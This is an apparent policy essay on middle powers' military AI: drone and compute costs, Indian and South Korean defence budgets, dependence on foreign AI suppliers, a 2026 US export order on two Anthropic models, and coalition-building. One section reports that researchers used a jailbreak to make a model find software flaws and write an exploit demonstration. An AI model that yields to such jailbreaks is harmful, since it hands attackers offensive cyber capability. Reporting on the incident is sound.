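Suppose a leader has four times the budget of a laggard and each spends 4% of it on drones, which comes to $12 billion for the leader and $3 billion for the laggard. After each pays a fixed cost of $2 billion, the leader can buy ten times as many drones. Under Lanchester's equations for aimed fire, the laggard's drones would then have to be 100 times as effective as the leader's to fight to a draw, compared with 16 times if there were no fixed cost. The laggard could reduce the leader's numerical advantage to four to one by spending 6% of its budget instead of 4%, but it would have to cut $1.5 billion from other spending.

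The example assumes that both states need the same system. A leader with interests on several continents may need software that can recognise vehicles in jungle, desert and snow. A laggard that expects to defend one border can train its software for one landscape and one enemy's equipment, so its F would be lower, perhaps much lower.

A state can also leave the largest fixed costs to technology companies. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware for one planned Oracle system, with 131,072 Nvidia chips, would cost about $6.6 billion. Few defence ministries could justify buying that, but technology companies can spread the cost over civilian customers, and a state that downloads an open-weight model pays none of it. Its armed forces then pay mostly for integration, data and testing, which cost less but have no civilian customers to share the expense.

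Running a model in war takes little compute. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, reports that the Maven Smart System's use in the Iran war peaked at roughly 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words that a model reads or writes) a day. The Chinese company DeepSeek said in early 2025 that it had processed about 776 billion tokens in a day on an average of some 1,800 chips. At that rate, Maven's peak would need fewer than 50 chips. A model that took 20 times as much compute would need about 1,000, less than 3% of what India's national programme owns. These estimates leave out the separate software that searches video and radar images, and the spare machines a careful military would want in several places in case the enemy hit some of them. Even so, scarce compute explains why middle powers don't train frontier models much better than it explains why their armies don't use AI.

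### India's defence budget

India had the fifth-largest military budget in the world in 2024. PRS Legislative Research, an Indian institute that analyses legislation and budgets, cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figures of $86 billion for India and $314 billion for China, 3.6 times as much. The ratio has probably changed little since, because both countries have kept raising their budgets.

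Comparing Chinese and Indian spending in dollars gives only a rough guide to the balance between the two countries, because China also has to prepare for war with the United States over Taiwan. Dollar figures also understate what both countries get for their money at home, where soldiers and engineers cost less than in the United States. That advantage doesn't help India buy from Nvidia, which charges in dollars.

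India's more serious problem is how little of its defence budget goes on equipment. In 2026–27, pay and pensions take 44% of the defence ministry's 7.85 trillion rupees. Capital outlay, which covers weapons, ships and aircraft but also construction and land, gets 29%, although a parliamentary committee has recommended 40%. Research and development gets 7% of capital outlay, or about $1.8 billion at 91 rupees to the dollar. The ministry has set aside more than twice as much to pay another government department for the use of radio spectrum, including arrears.

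Pensions alone take 22% of India's defence budget, up from 16% in 2000–01. Since 1965 India has raised the minimum service for ordinary soldiers from seven years to 17. Soldiers qualify for a pension after 15, so nearly everyone who completes a term of service now gets one, and there are about 3.3 million defence pensioners. In 2022 the government began recruiting soldiers for four years, with no pension for the majority who then leave. This should eventually save a great deal of money, but it won't reduce the pensions India already owes.

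Old contracts also tie up much of India's equipment budget. In 2019–20, payments due on earlier purchases came to 1.14 trillion rupees, while the armed forces' whole modernisation budget was 0.81 trillion. India has not published the figure since. A ministry in that position has to delay either old bills or new projects, which include most AI projects.

AI also competes with more basic needs. In 2023 an Indian parliamentary committee found that only 15% of the army's equipment was of the newest generation, half the proportion it considered ideal, and 45% was old. At the end of 2024 the air force had 31 of its 42 authorised fighter squadrons, and in February 2026 the government approved the purchase of 114 French Rafale jets. It is hard to call this the wrong choice, because if Tarapore is right that a Himalayan war would depend on ground forces, India cannot simply cut infantry to pay for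 software. But as in the drone example, a state that keeps its AI spending small to protect everything else may spend nearly all of it on fixed costs.

### Chips, factories and reform in India

All 38,000 chips in India's national AI programme are foreign. According to Gupta, 90% of India's AI computing runs on American servers. More money would let India own more of the servers, but the processors inside would still come from abroad. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* reports that Taiwan's TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and that three American companies have well over 60% of the global cloud market. If a supplier cut India off, a rented service could stop the same day, but the chips India already has would keep working.

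India's drone industry is growing from a low base. The army's own workshops have made 819 drones so far, according to PRS Legislative Research. Private firms make many more. An air force competition for drone swarms led to an order worth about $33 million. But Ukraine, with a smaller defence budget, produces millions of drones, and Späth counts more than 200 Ukrainian companies that help make AI-enabled ones.

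*A Halting Turn* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes worries about "white labelling", in which a company imports a foreign drone and sells it under an Indian brand. Reliance on foreign systems and parts matters most when they come from the likely enemy. Lalwani notes that India still depends on China for battery technology and rare earths, and that China has at times restricted exports of the rare-earth magnets needed for small electric motors. China has also held back tunnel-boring machines and slowed the movement of Chinese engineers to Apple's main supplier in India. In a war with China, an Indian drone factory could therefore run out of motors even if it had plenty of orders and cash.

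Indian defence exports have risen from about $60 million to $4 billion in twelve years, which suggests that many Indian firms make products foreign buyers want. Mukherjee, who directs the research centre Carnegie India, credits the government with dropping its old suspicion of private arms companies. Those companies still face a procurement system that Mukherjee calls archaic and slow. Slow procurement does more harm with AI models than with howitzers, because models go out of date much faster.

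India's military organisation has changed slowly as well. In August 2019 Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the post of Chief of Defence Staff, whose tasks came to include creating theatre commands, in which one officer controls the army, navy and air force units in an area. By August 2026 India still had none, and each service still ran its own commands. Mukherjee blames opposition within the military and thinks only political leaders can overcome it.

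Separate commands make AI harder to use, because software that combines sensor data works best when one headquarters can see all the data and give orders based on it. The air defence network that performed well in May 2025 shows that Indian forces can build such a system for a single mission. Extending it to artillery, ships and ground troops would raise the question of who is in charge, which the services have avoided for seven years.

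### South Korea's different limits

South Korea's shortages are almost the reverse of India's. It has about 52 million people, less than 4% of India's population, yet its defence budget in 2024 was more than half of India's.

South Korea is strong in industry. It produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to a South Korean ministry's count from Epoch AI's list, cited by Brookings. South Korean companies lead the world in the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. MacroPolo ranks South Korea and China as the best in their region at keeping the AI researchers they train. South Korea's arms factories are also fast. Poland ordered K2 tanks in August 2022 and received the first ones that December.

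South Korea is short of soldiers. Its active forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to roughly 450,000 in 2025, because so few boys had been born two decades earlier. North Korea has more than a million. More spending cannot increase the number of 20-year-olds in time, so South Korea has more to gain than India from software that replaces people. Späth cites an American test in which a 20-person targeting cell using Maven was as efficient as a cell of about 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One test against a 20-year-old benchmark is weak evidence, and the result may not apply to infantry units. But even a tenth of that saving would help a great deal in an army that cannot fill its ranks.

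South Korea makes much of the memory used with processors but still depends on other countries for the processors themselves. Its planned $75 billion of spending on sovereign AI will not change this soon. India faces the same limit on chips and is far more constrained than South Korea by its budget and organisation.

### Which limits money can lift

China's experience with chips is the best evidence that spending cannot quickly remove every limit. China has far more money than any middle power and has made chips a national priority for years. Yet Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI processors, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. American export controls explain much of this gap. A middle power friendly to the United States would not face those controls,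 but it would still have to learn what TSMC's engineers have learned over decades.

Munitions are simpler, but they also take time to produce. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million artillery shells within a year, but delivered only about half by the deadline. Europe could afford the rest but did not have enough factories, explosives or propellant to make them.

The divisions in this table are rough, and they assume that foreign governments permit the sales.

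| Input | What money can do within about two years | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Rent cloud capacity, buy chips and build a data centre | Set up an advanced chip industry |
| Electricity | Outbid other users, install generators on site | Build high-voltage lines and nuclear plants |
| Researchers | Raise pay and attract emigrants home | Train new ones, build laboratories they want to join |
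| Drones and shells | Add shifts, import parts, stockpile | Build explosives plants, replace a rival's magnets and batteries |
| Defence budget | Borrow or raise taxes to buy equipment | Reduce pay and pension commitments |
| Procurement and command | Hire engineers and testers | Change purchasing rules, promotions and who commands whom |

Stockpiling deserves more attention than it usually gets. A state cannot stockpile a model that runs on someone else's server, as Winter-Levy and Leicht observe, but it can stockpile chips, magnets and downloaded models. The chips become outdated within a few years, but they only have to last through the war, and running Maven-like software would not take many of them.

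If India raised capital outlay to the recommended 40% of its defence budget, it would have about $9 billion more a year for equipment. That would cover the fixed costs of several AI systems and many drones, but the army, navy and air force would still have to agree on who commands them.

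## Buying from a leader or allying with one

The quickest way for a middle power to catch up is to import what it lacks. It can buy chips, rent a model, order a finished system such as Maven, or join an alliance whose leading member shares all of these. But the supplier and its government then have some control over what the buyer's forces can do.

### What a buyer gets

The main benefit of importing a system is that it saves time. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, about six months after setting out what it needed. Building a comparable system from scratch would have taken years. Allies that use the same software can also pass targets and orders to each other without converting them first, and an ally with many satellites can share warnings that the buyer could never have collected itself. If the Indian general who spoke of "live inputs" was right, Pakistan got all of these benefits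 from China in May 2025.

NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help during a November exercise, according to Tucker (2026) in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*.

In return, the buyer accepts that the supplier may refuse a request, delay it, degrade the service or forbid changes to the product. The United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, after a quarrel between the two countries' presidents. During the pause, Ukraine also lost access to commercial satellite images it received through an American government programme.

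### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive cyber work.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

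Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter cited the risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern using the models. The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, which Amazon researchers had used to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem and denied any link to the company's earlier disputes with the government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026). A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the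 White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, which China might also have tried to copy by distillation.

Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak had exposed nothing special, because every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If so, the order kept from America's allies something that China already had. Anthropic ran that test itself, but more than 80 cyber security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. However, Anthropic expects someone to find a much broader jailbreak eventually, so the government's worry was not absurd, though it is harder to see why it justified acting in 90 minutes.

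The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with staff in Canada sued. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&amp;P Global (2026).

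The government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

Fable 5 came back slightly worse for some users. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also diverts harmless coding requests to an older model more often. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. In his letter of 30 June withdrawing the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane notes that the letter contained no criteria for doing so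 and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### How the allies fared

Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, and that officials indicated any relaxation would probably apply to every country at once. Washington had reportedly meant to make Anthropic withdraw the models altogether while officials assessed them, rather than to target Britain or Europe, so an ally can apparently lose access because of a quarrel it has no part in.

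The European Union had to negotiate with the White House rather than with Anthropic. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, among the organisations that lost access without notice. ENISA had probably only been promised access, since later reports date its first tests to September. At the G7 summit in France, leaders discussed a scheme that would let "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that French president Emmanuel Macron raised the matter directly with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

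When NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, the controls were no longer in force, but the grievance remained because the United States still decided which allies could use the models best at finding software flaws. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, had been allowed even to evaluate Mythos. In *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) expected the official programme to barely mention the dispute. Anthropic was meanwhile planning to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but Axios pointed out in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that the Commerce Department could still withdraw that access.

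ENISA began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, 93 days after its release. The export controls were in force for only 18 of those days, so most of the delay had another cause, presumably talks among Anthropic, Washington and Brussels. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Anthropic also released 5.1 without first letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

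The wait removed most of the benefit ENISA got from having a powerful ally. In October, a developer released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the downloadable Chinese model that matched Mythos 5 in the institute's tests. After months of diplomacy, ENISA was therefore only about a month ahead of an organisation that had simply waited. Those tests were narrow, though, and a European agency might hesitate to rely on a Chinese model.

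### Starlink, Planet Labs and the Rafale

Suppliers had interfered with customers' wars before. The best-known case involves Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives lost their connection on the way to Russian warships in Crimea and washed ashore. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage. Musk replied that SpaceX had not deactivated anything but had refused an emergency request to activate the service as far as Sevastopol (Fortune, 2023), and Isaacson accepted the correction.

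Either way, Musk decided whether the attack could go ahead, but the remedy depends on which version is true. If SpaceX never covered the area, a contract specifying where the service had to work might have prevented the failure. No military contract existed at the time, according to Fortune's *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?* (2023). A Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal (2025) found that in a separate incident, in the same year as the planned attack, Musk did have service shut off over Kherson and other regions, and that Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon, which could explain very little.

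The problem recurred in October 2026, even though the Pentagon was by then paying. On the morning of 14 October, Ukrainian soldiers reported restrictions on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, which they need to stay in contact with fast-moving drones. Ukraine was in an escalating dispute with the Trump administration at the time. Musk and the White House denied responsibility, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry said the next day that the system was working again, but disruption at the front lasted about a week. PBS News' *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction* (2026) then reported that Musk had admitted responsibility. Tucker (2026), in *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say*, quotes an ally's reaction: "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for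 it."

The same control had helped Ukraine eight months earlier. In February SpaceX cut off Russian forces that were using Starlink, which confused Russian units and appears to have slowed their advance, according to BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026). Russian troops had come to depend on the service even though Russia had no agreement with SpaceX.

Planet Labs, an American company that sells satellite images, withheld its images of Iran and the surrounding region indefinitely during the 2026 war at the White House's request. It now releases them only case by case. A state that relied on those images to watch the Gulf lost them even if it had no part in the war.

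India's dependence on France for its Rafale fighters is milder. France kept the source code for the aircraft's radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment, so India needs French permission to make substantial changes, including fitting its own weapons. But France cannot switch off the jets by closing an account, and India flew them in May 2025. If relations sour, India will keep the aircraft but may struggle to get spare parts.

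| Case | What the buyer lost | Who decided | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | Coverage for one attack | Musk | Service elsewhere |
| Starshield, October 2026 | Full use of a military link | Musk, by his own account | A restricted service |
| Planet Labs, 2026 | New images of a war zone | The company, at the White House's request | Images released case by case |
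| Rafale | The right to modify | France | The aircraft as delivered |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All access for 18 days | The US government and Anthropic | Older models |

A buyer keeps far more control when it holds the product than when it rents a service. Gupta worries most about a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier quietly slows a service or makes a model less accurate and can deny it. Gupta suggests that a delay of 200 milliseconds could spoil a strike. That seems unlikely for planning software, which saves minutes or hours. Weapons that need faster reactions usually carry their own computers. A secret loss of accuracy would be more dangerous, because the buyer might keep trusting the answers.

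### Trading data centres for access

Anton Leicht makes the most developed case for importing AI anyway. He argues that small differences in capability may decide economic and military competition and that attackers will have models close to the frontier, so a state with much weaker AI accepts a serious security risk. He also thinks middle powers cannot build frontier models themselves and will waste years if they try.

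The argument is strongest for cyber defence, where a few months' lead exposes real flaws. It is weaker for scheduling maintenance or drafting orders, where last year's model may do nearly as well.

Leicht thinks ordinary subscriptions are inadequate because the companies that sell them keep changing prices and products. He proposes "compute for access" instead. A middle power provides sites, electricity or money for data centres in return for a long-term agreement with a leading developer, backed by both governments. The agreement guarantees the state certain capabilities and sets conditions for the developer's contracts with private firms. A technology deal between Britain and the United States came closest to this, but it has stalled.

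He separates the risks to an importer into levels, because each needs a different remedy:

1. The supplier raises prices or sells a weaker version. The buyer can answer by making its software work with several models, so that it can switch.
2. The supplier rations a scarce service, perhaps because it needs the chips for training. Several suppliers in different places help, and so do data centres at home.
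3. The supplier or its government cuts the buyer off. Secure domestic data centres for military work, and a weaker model from a close ally, limit the damage but cannot remove it.

Leicht describes the last of these as a nuclear option, since it would wreck the exporting country's credibility for a long time. That prospect did not stop Washington in June. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the think tank R Street Institute, argues that the order showed every customer that the United States can cut off access at any time without giving reasons, which undermines the US campaign to export American AI. But the order was brief, and the government seems to have been thinking about a jailbreak rather than customers, so the threat of lost sales may deter a deliberate cut-off better than a hasty one.

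The British foreign policy institute Chatham House calls full commitment to one superpower "alignment", and considers it sensible for states with urgent threats or little technical capacity. Its main example is the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. The Emirates offered capital, energy and a useful location, and in return gained access to advanced models and a large data centre. Chatham House warns that an aligned state has few options if its patron's priorities change, and may lose access to the rival bloc's technology.

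How much leverage a host state gets from a data centre depends partly on who paid for it. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain", in which a mining company is in the stronger bargaining position until it has built the mine, and then the host government is, because the company cannot take the mine away. If an American company pays for a data centre abroad, the host gains leverage in the same way. If the host pays, its own money is tied up in a building that is worth much less without American models. Either way, a host that seized the site would get the chips in it but no replacements and no new models.

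The June order applied to foreigners of every nationality, with no exemption even for the Emirates. It did not directly affect the Emirates' deal, which is with OpenAI, but OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models that month at the government's request. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help set such controls instead of having them imposed.

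### India and Pax Silica

In February 2026, on the last day of its AI summit, India signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition that coordinates policy on the AI supply chain, from critical minerals and chip plants to the use of frontier models. A senior American official presented Pax Silica as a refusal of "weaponized dependency", but Gupta calls India's position "managed dependency" because India joined a supply chain it does not control.

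Signing Pax Silica did not protect India four months later. It did not protect the EU either, which joined with several European governments in late June while the order still kept them from using Fable 5. So far, Pax Silica looks more useful for obtaining minerals and components than for obtaining models. That may be reason enough for India to belong, since its drone makers need alternatives to Chinese magnets and batteries.

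### Hedging between suppliers

A state can hedge by buying from several suppliers and building its own systems only where independence matters most. Chatham House gives the example of Japan, which rents American cloud services, uses Nvidia chips, works with the Japanese company SoftBank and pays for Japanese-language models for government use.

The EU's experience in 2026 shows the value of a second supplier. While the EU had no access to Mythos, it could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

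But this worked because the June order named only one company. Suppose any given American supplier has a 10% chance of being unavailable when a war starts. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing two suppliers at once is 1%. If about half of the 10% is instead the risk of an order from Washington that covers every American company, the chance of losing both is about 5.3%, and with a third American supplier the chance of losing all three is still 5.0%. Pairing one American supplier with a downloaded model on the buyer's own chips brings the chance of losing both back down to 1%, if the downloaded model also has a 10% chance of failing, for unrelated reasons.

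These percentages are invented, but the pattern should hold whenever suppliers answer to the same government. This pattern also makes hedging harder in AI than in fighter jets, which India buys from both France and Russia. Only American and Chinese companies sell frontier models, and Chinese law requires Chinese firms to cooperate with the security services. Beijing cannot switch off a Chinese model that India has downloaded, but the model might contain hidden weaknesses, and India would have to take that risk seriously if it meant to use the model against China.

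Hedging costs money too. Every extra model needs its own testing and connections to the rest of the system, and these fixed costs weigh most on small budgets. Chatham House adds that buying from everyone may make everyone suspicious, and thinks hedging suits states such as Japan and Singapore, which have deep expertise and face no immediate threat to their existence. By that standard, Ukraine has to align. It cannot offend the supplier of its satellite links in the middle of a war, and the events of October showed how exposed that leaves it.

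A state can combine the two strategies by aligning with a leader for access to frontier models and keeping a downloaded model in reserve. This is close to what Leicht recommends.

### Making access dependable

Better contracts would help with the milder risks. Spencer Fane advises business customers to require notice of any threatened export control, help in moving to another model, and lower fees while a service is down. Gupta wants military contracts to go further by forbidding a supplier to withdraw service during a conflict and requiring it to disclose any material change in a model's accuracy. The buyer should also test for such changes by running a fixed set of its own questions every week and comparing the scores.

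However, no contract can oblige a company to defy its own government. In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and any supplier facing those will break the contract and pay damages to the foreign ministry. Only the government that could issue such an order can protect a buyer from it. Chatham House recommends bilateral agreements that guarantee access and state when either side may suspend it. Washington would probably insist on an exception for national security, which is the reason it gave in June. A promised notice period might be easier to win, but it would need to be at least as long as the buyer takes to switch models. Thirty days' notice would only partly protect a state that needs 60 days to switch.

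Technical arrangements depend less on promises. Google sells a version of its cloud that runs inside the customer's building with no outside connection, and NATO ordered it in November 2025 for a training centre. A model installed this way should keep running if relations break down, although updates and spare parts would stop. Developers may refuse to install their best models abroad, because anyone who stole the parameters would have the whole product. The US government could also forbid the export. Buyers will therefore often have to choose between the newest model on someone else's servers and an older one on their own.

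When a state buys weapons, the right to modify them matters as much as continued supply. Modifying them does not always require the full source code. To fit an Indian missile to a French jet, engineers mainly need a documented interface between the missile and the aircraft's computer, which the seller may share more readily than its radar software. Buyers have the most bargaining power before they sign, so India's planned purchase of 114 more Rafales gives it a rare chance to ask for such an interface.

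Whatever agreement it signs, a buyer can find out how much it depends on a foreign service by running an exercise with that service switched off. In June, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that other software might be calling the suspended models without their knowledge. An air defence headquarters would do better to discover such a link in peacetime, when it has time to install a substitute and train staff to use it.

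## Building at home, pooling resources and holding a bottleneck

A middle power that does not want to rely on a supplier's goodwill can build more of the AI stack itself, share the cost with other states, or control something the leader needs. India, South Korea and France have built language models, but on American chips. A coalition could afford far more chips if its members stayed together long enough. A few middle powers make machines and components that the American AI industry cannot do without, although they have rarely got much in return.

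### France's downloadable model

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, previewed its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026. It trained the model from scratch in about two months, on 4,000 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026). Mistral planned to give government authorities, developers and cyber security specialists about three weeks to test the model before publishing the weights. When the weights came out, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that further training in those weeks had raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence.

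Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. At one byte each, the parameters take up about a terabyte. A server with eight Nvidia Blackwell processors has about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so a headquarters or a large warship could run the model on one machine with no outside connection, subject to Mistral's licence.

The model and data centres are European, but the processors are American. Brookings adds that Mistral increasingly relies on Microsoft for financing and customers. Mistral's largest shareholder, however, is the Dutch lithography company ASML, which bought a stake of about 11% in 2025.

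In December 2025 the French armed forces ministry signed an agreement that gives all its services access to Mistral's models on infrastructure the ministry controls. The French company Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplied the ministry's classified AI supercomputer, which is outside Paris. France can therefore keep secret data at home, but it has published little about how the models have changed operations.

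### South Korea's moving target

In June 2025 South Korea launched a contest to build a national AI model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's best. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, reported that the government initially chose five teams. The rules favoured models built from scratch. In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated Naver Cloud because its entry used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba.

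The three remaining teams are LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. The state is giving each team chips that would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent for six months, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026). *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reported that the government now admits the AI landscape has changed drastically since the government set the target, particularly after Claude Mythos appeared.

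How hard the target is to reach depends on the measure. At the 4.7-month doubling time AISI estimated for cyber tasks, a model at 95% of the leader's level would be only about ten days behind. On a test scored out of 100, a model with 95% of the leader's score could be a year behind.

South Korea has responded with a second, larger project, due to start in March 2027. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the state will invest 4.7 trillion won, mostly in 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, and that companies must match the sum. Officials want a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-weight ones, which is an easier goal than overtaking the leading American models. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the country needs both projects, because companies and public bodies would use whichever model is better.

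South Korea's armed forces have not waited for a winner. In July a defence ministry official said that, given the military's budget and time, the realistic course was to tune proven civilian models (ZDNet Korea, *국방부 "민간 모델로 한국형 통합 플랫폼 구축"*, 2026). The ministry had also invited bids to put a military language model into its command system. *'국방 특화 LLM' 사업 승자는…LIG·삼성SDS 컨소 vs 한화·네이버클라우드 컨소 격돌* (강, 2026) described a contest between two groups, one led by the arms maker LIG and the other by its rival Hanwha.

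Naver Cloud lost its place in the national contest but is part of Hanwha's group. It wants to put small data centres on ships and at frontline bases so that AI keeps running when the network fails, according to *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* (Lee, 2026). NC AI, which also dropped out of the contest, won a contract with the carmaker Hyundai's defence affiliate to build a robotics simulator for the state's defence research agency. In September the government chose a group led by Naver Cloud to build a cyber security model, a project accelerated by fears of losing access to foreign models, according to *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026).

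유 (2026) wrote in December, in *네이버는 지휘통제, SKT는 특화 LLM···IT 기업의 '국방 AI' 출사표*, that worries about security and control of data limit the use of foreign AI in defence, which leaves room for Korean companies. Most of these companies' work is still at the bid or contract stage, so there is little evidence yet of military gains.

### India's separate tracks

India spends much less on its national programme relative to its size. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about 104 billion rupees, roughly $1.2 billion, over five years. The mission subsidises computing time for companies and universities. It gave the start-up Sarvam AI access to 4,096 Nvidia processors, and Sarvam unveiled models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026. The larger model is about a tenth the size of Large 4. Its strength is Indian languages, which foreign developers have tended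 to neglect.

The IndiaAI Mission is a civilian programme, and India's military AI has mostly been developed outside it. The army developed Sanjay, a system that combines data from ground and aerial sensors, with the state-owned company Bharat Electronics, and began fielding it in 2025. In 2022 the defence ministry said it was setting aside 1 billion rupees a year for AI projects, about one rupee in every 8,000 of its current budget. That sum excludes AI in larger programmes such as Sanjay.

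| | India | South Korea | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign |
| Memory for AI processors | Foreign | Domestic | Foreign |
| Data centres | Indian firms, with foreign chips | Korean firms, with foreign chips | Mistral and others, with foreign chips |
| Models | Small to medium, strong in Indian languages | Several large ones, behind the frontier | One very large open-weight model |
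| Defence use | Mostly separate from the national programme | Bids and early contracts | Access for all services |

None of these countries controls its supply of processors. Their national programmes therefore protect them much better against a sudden cut-off than against a slow one, in which chips wear out and are not replaced. A state that has trained its own model can also adapt it to military data without showing that data to a foreign company.

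### The $500 billion estimate

A coalition could buy far more computing power than any of its members could alone. Days after the June order cut off Fable 5, Anton Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* that building a true frontier model would cost a group of democracies about $500 billion over four years. He describes his figures as informed guesses, meant to be right within an order of magnitude.

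| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power rented or taken over at the start | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power plants and grid | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign coding agents | $3 billion |
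| Total | $486–511 billion |

The number of chips is Leicht's estimate of what one large American developer has on order. The project would have fewer customers to serve than that developer but might need more computing power for research. Staff would be expensive because the project could not offer shares that might soar in value. Leicht allows $40 billion for about 3,000 technical employees, or $3.3 million per person per year. The political payments would cover measures such as cheaper electricity for industry and money for regions that host data centres.

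His largest item may well be too low, at $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including the building around it. South Korea has budgeted about $290,000 for each of its 10,000 processors, and at that price three million would cost about $870 billion. However, Rubin chips are newer and faster than Blackwell ones, so the coalition would need fewer of them, and the Korean sum may cover more than hardware. His electricity estimate looks low too. Running 5.5 gigawatts for a year takes about 48 terawatt-hours. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that would cost nearly all of the $3 billion he allows for four years, but even four times that sum would add less than 2% to the total.

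Leicht thinks the most likely founding members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Together they produced roughly $23 trillion in 2024 and spent about $430 billion on defence. The project would cost $125 billion a year, or about 0.5% of their output and 29% of their defence spending. If Britain, Japan and South Korea joined, those shares would fall to about 0.4% and 20%. The coalition could afford the project, but trimming existing defence budgets would not cover it.

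### Why Leicht doubts it will happen

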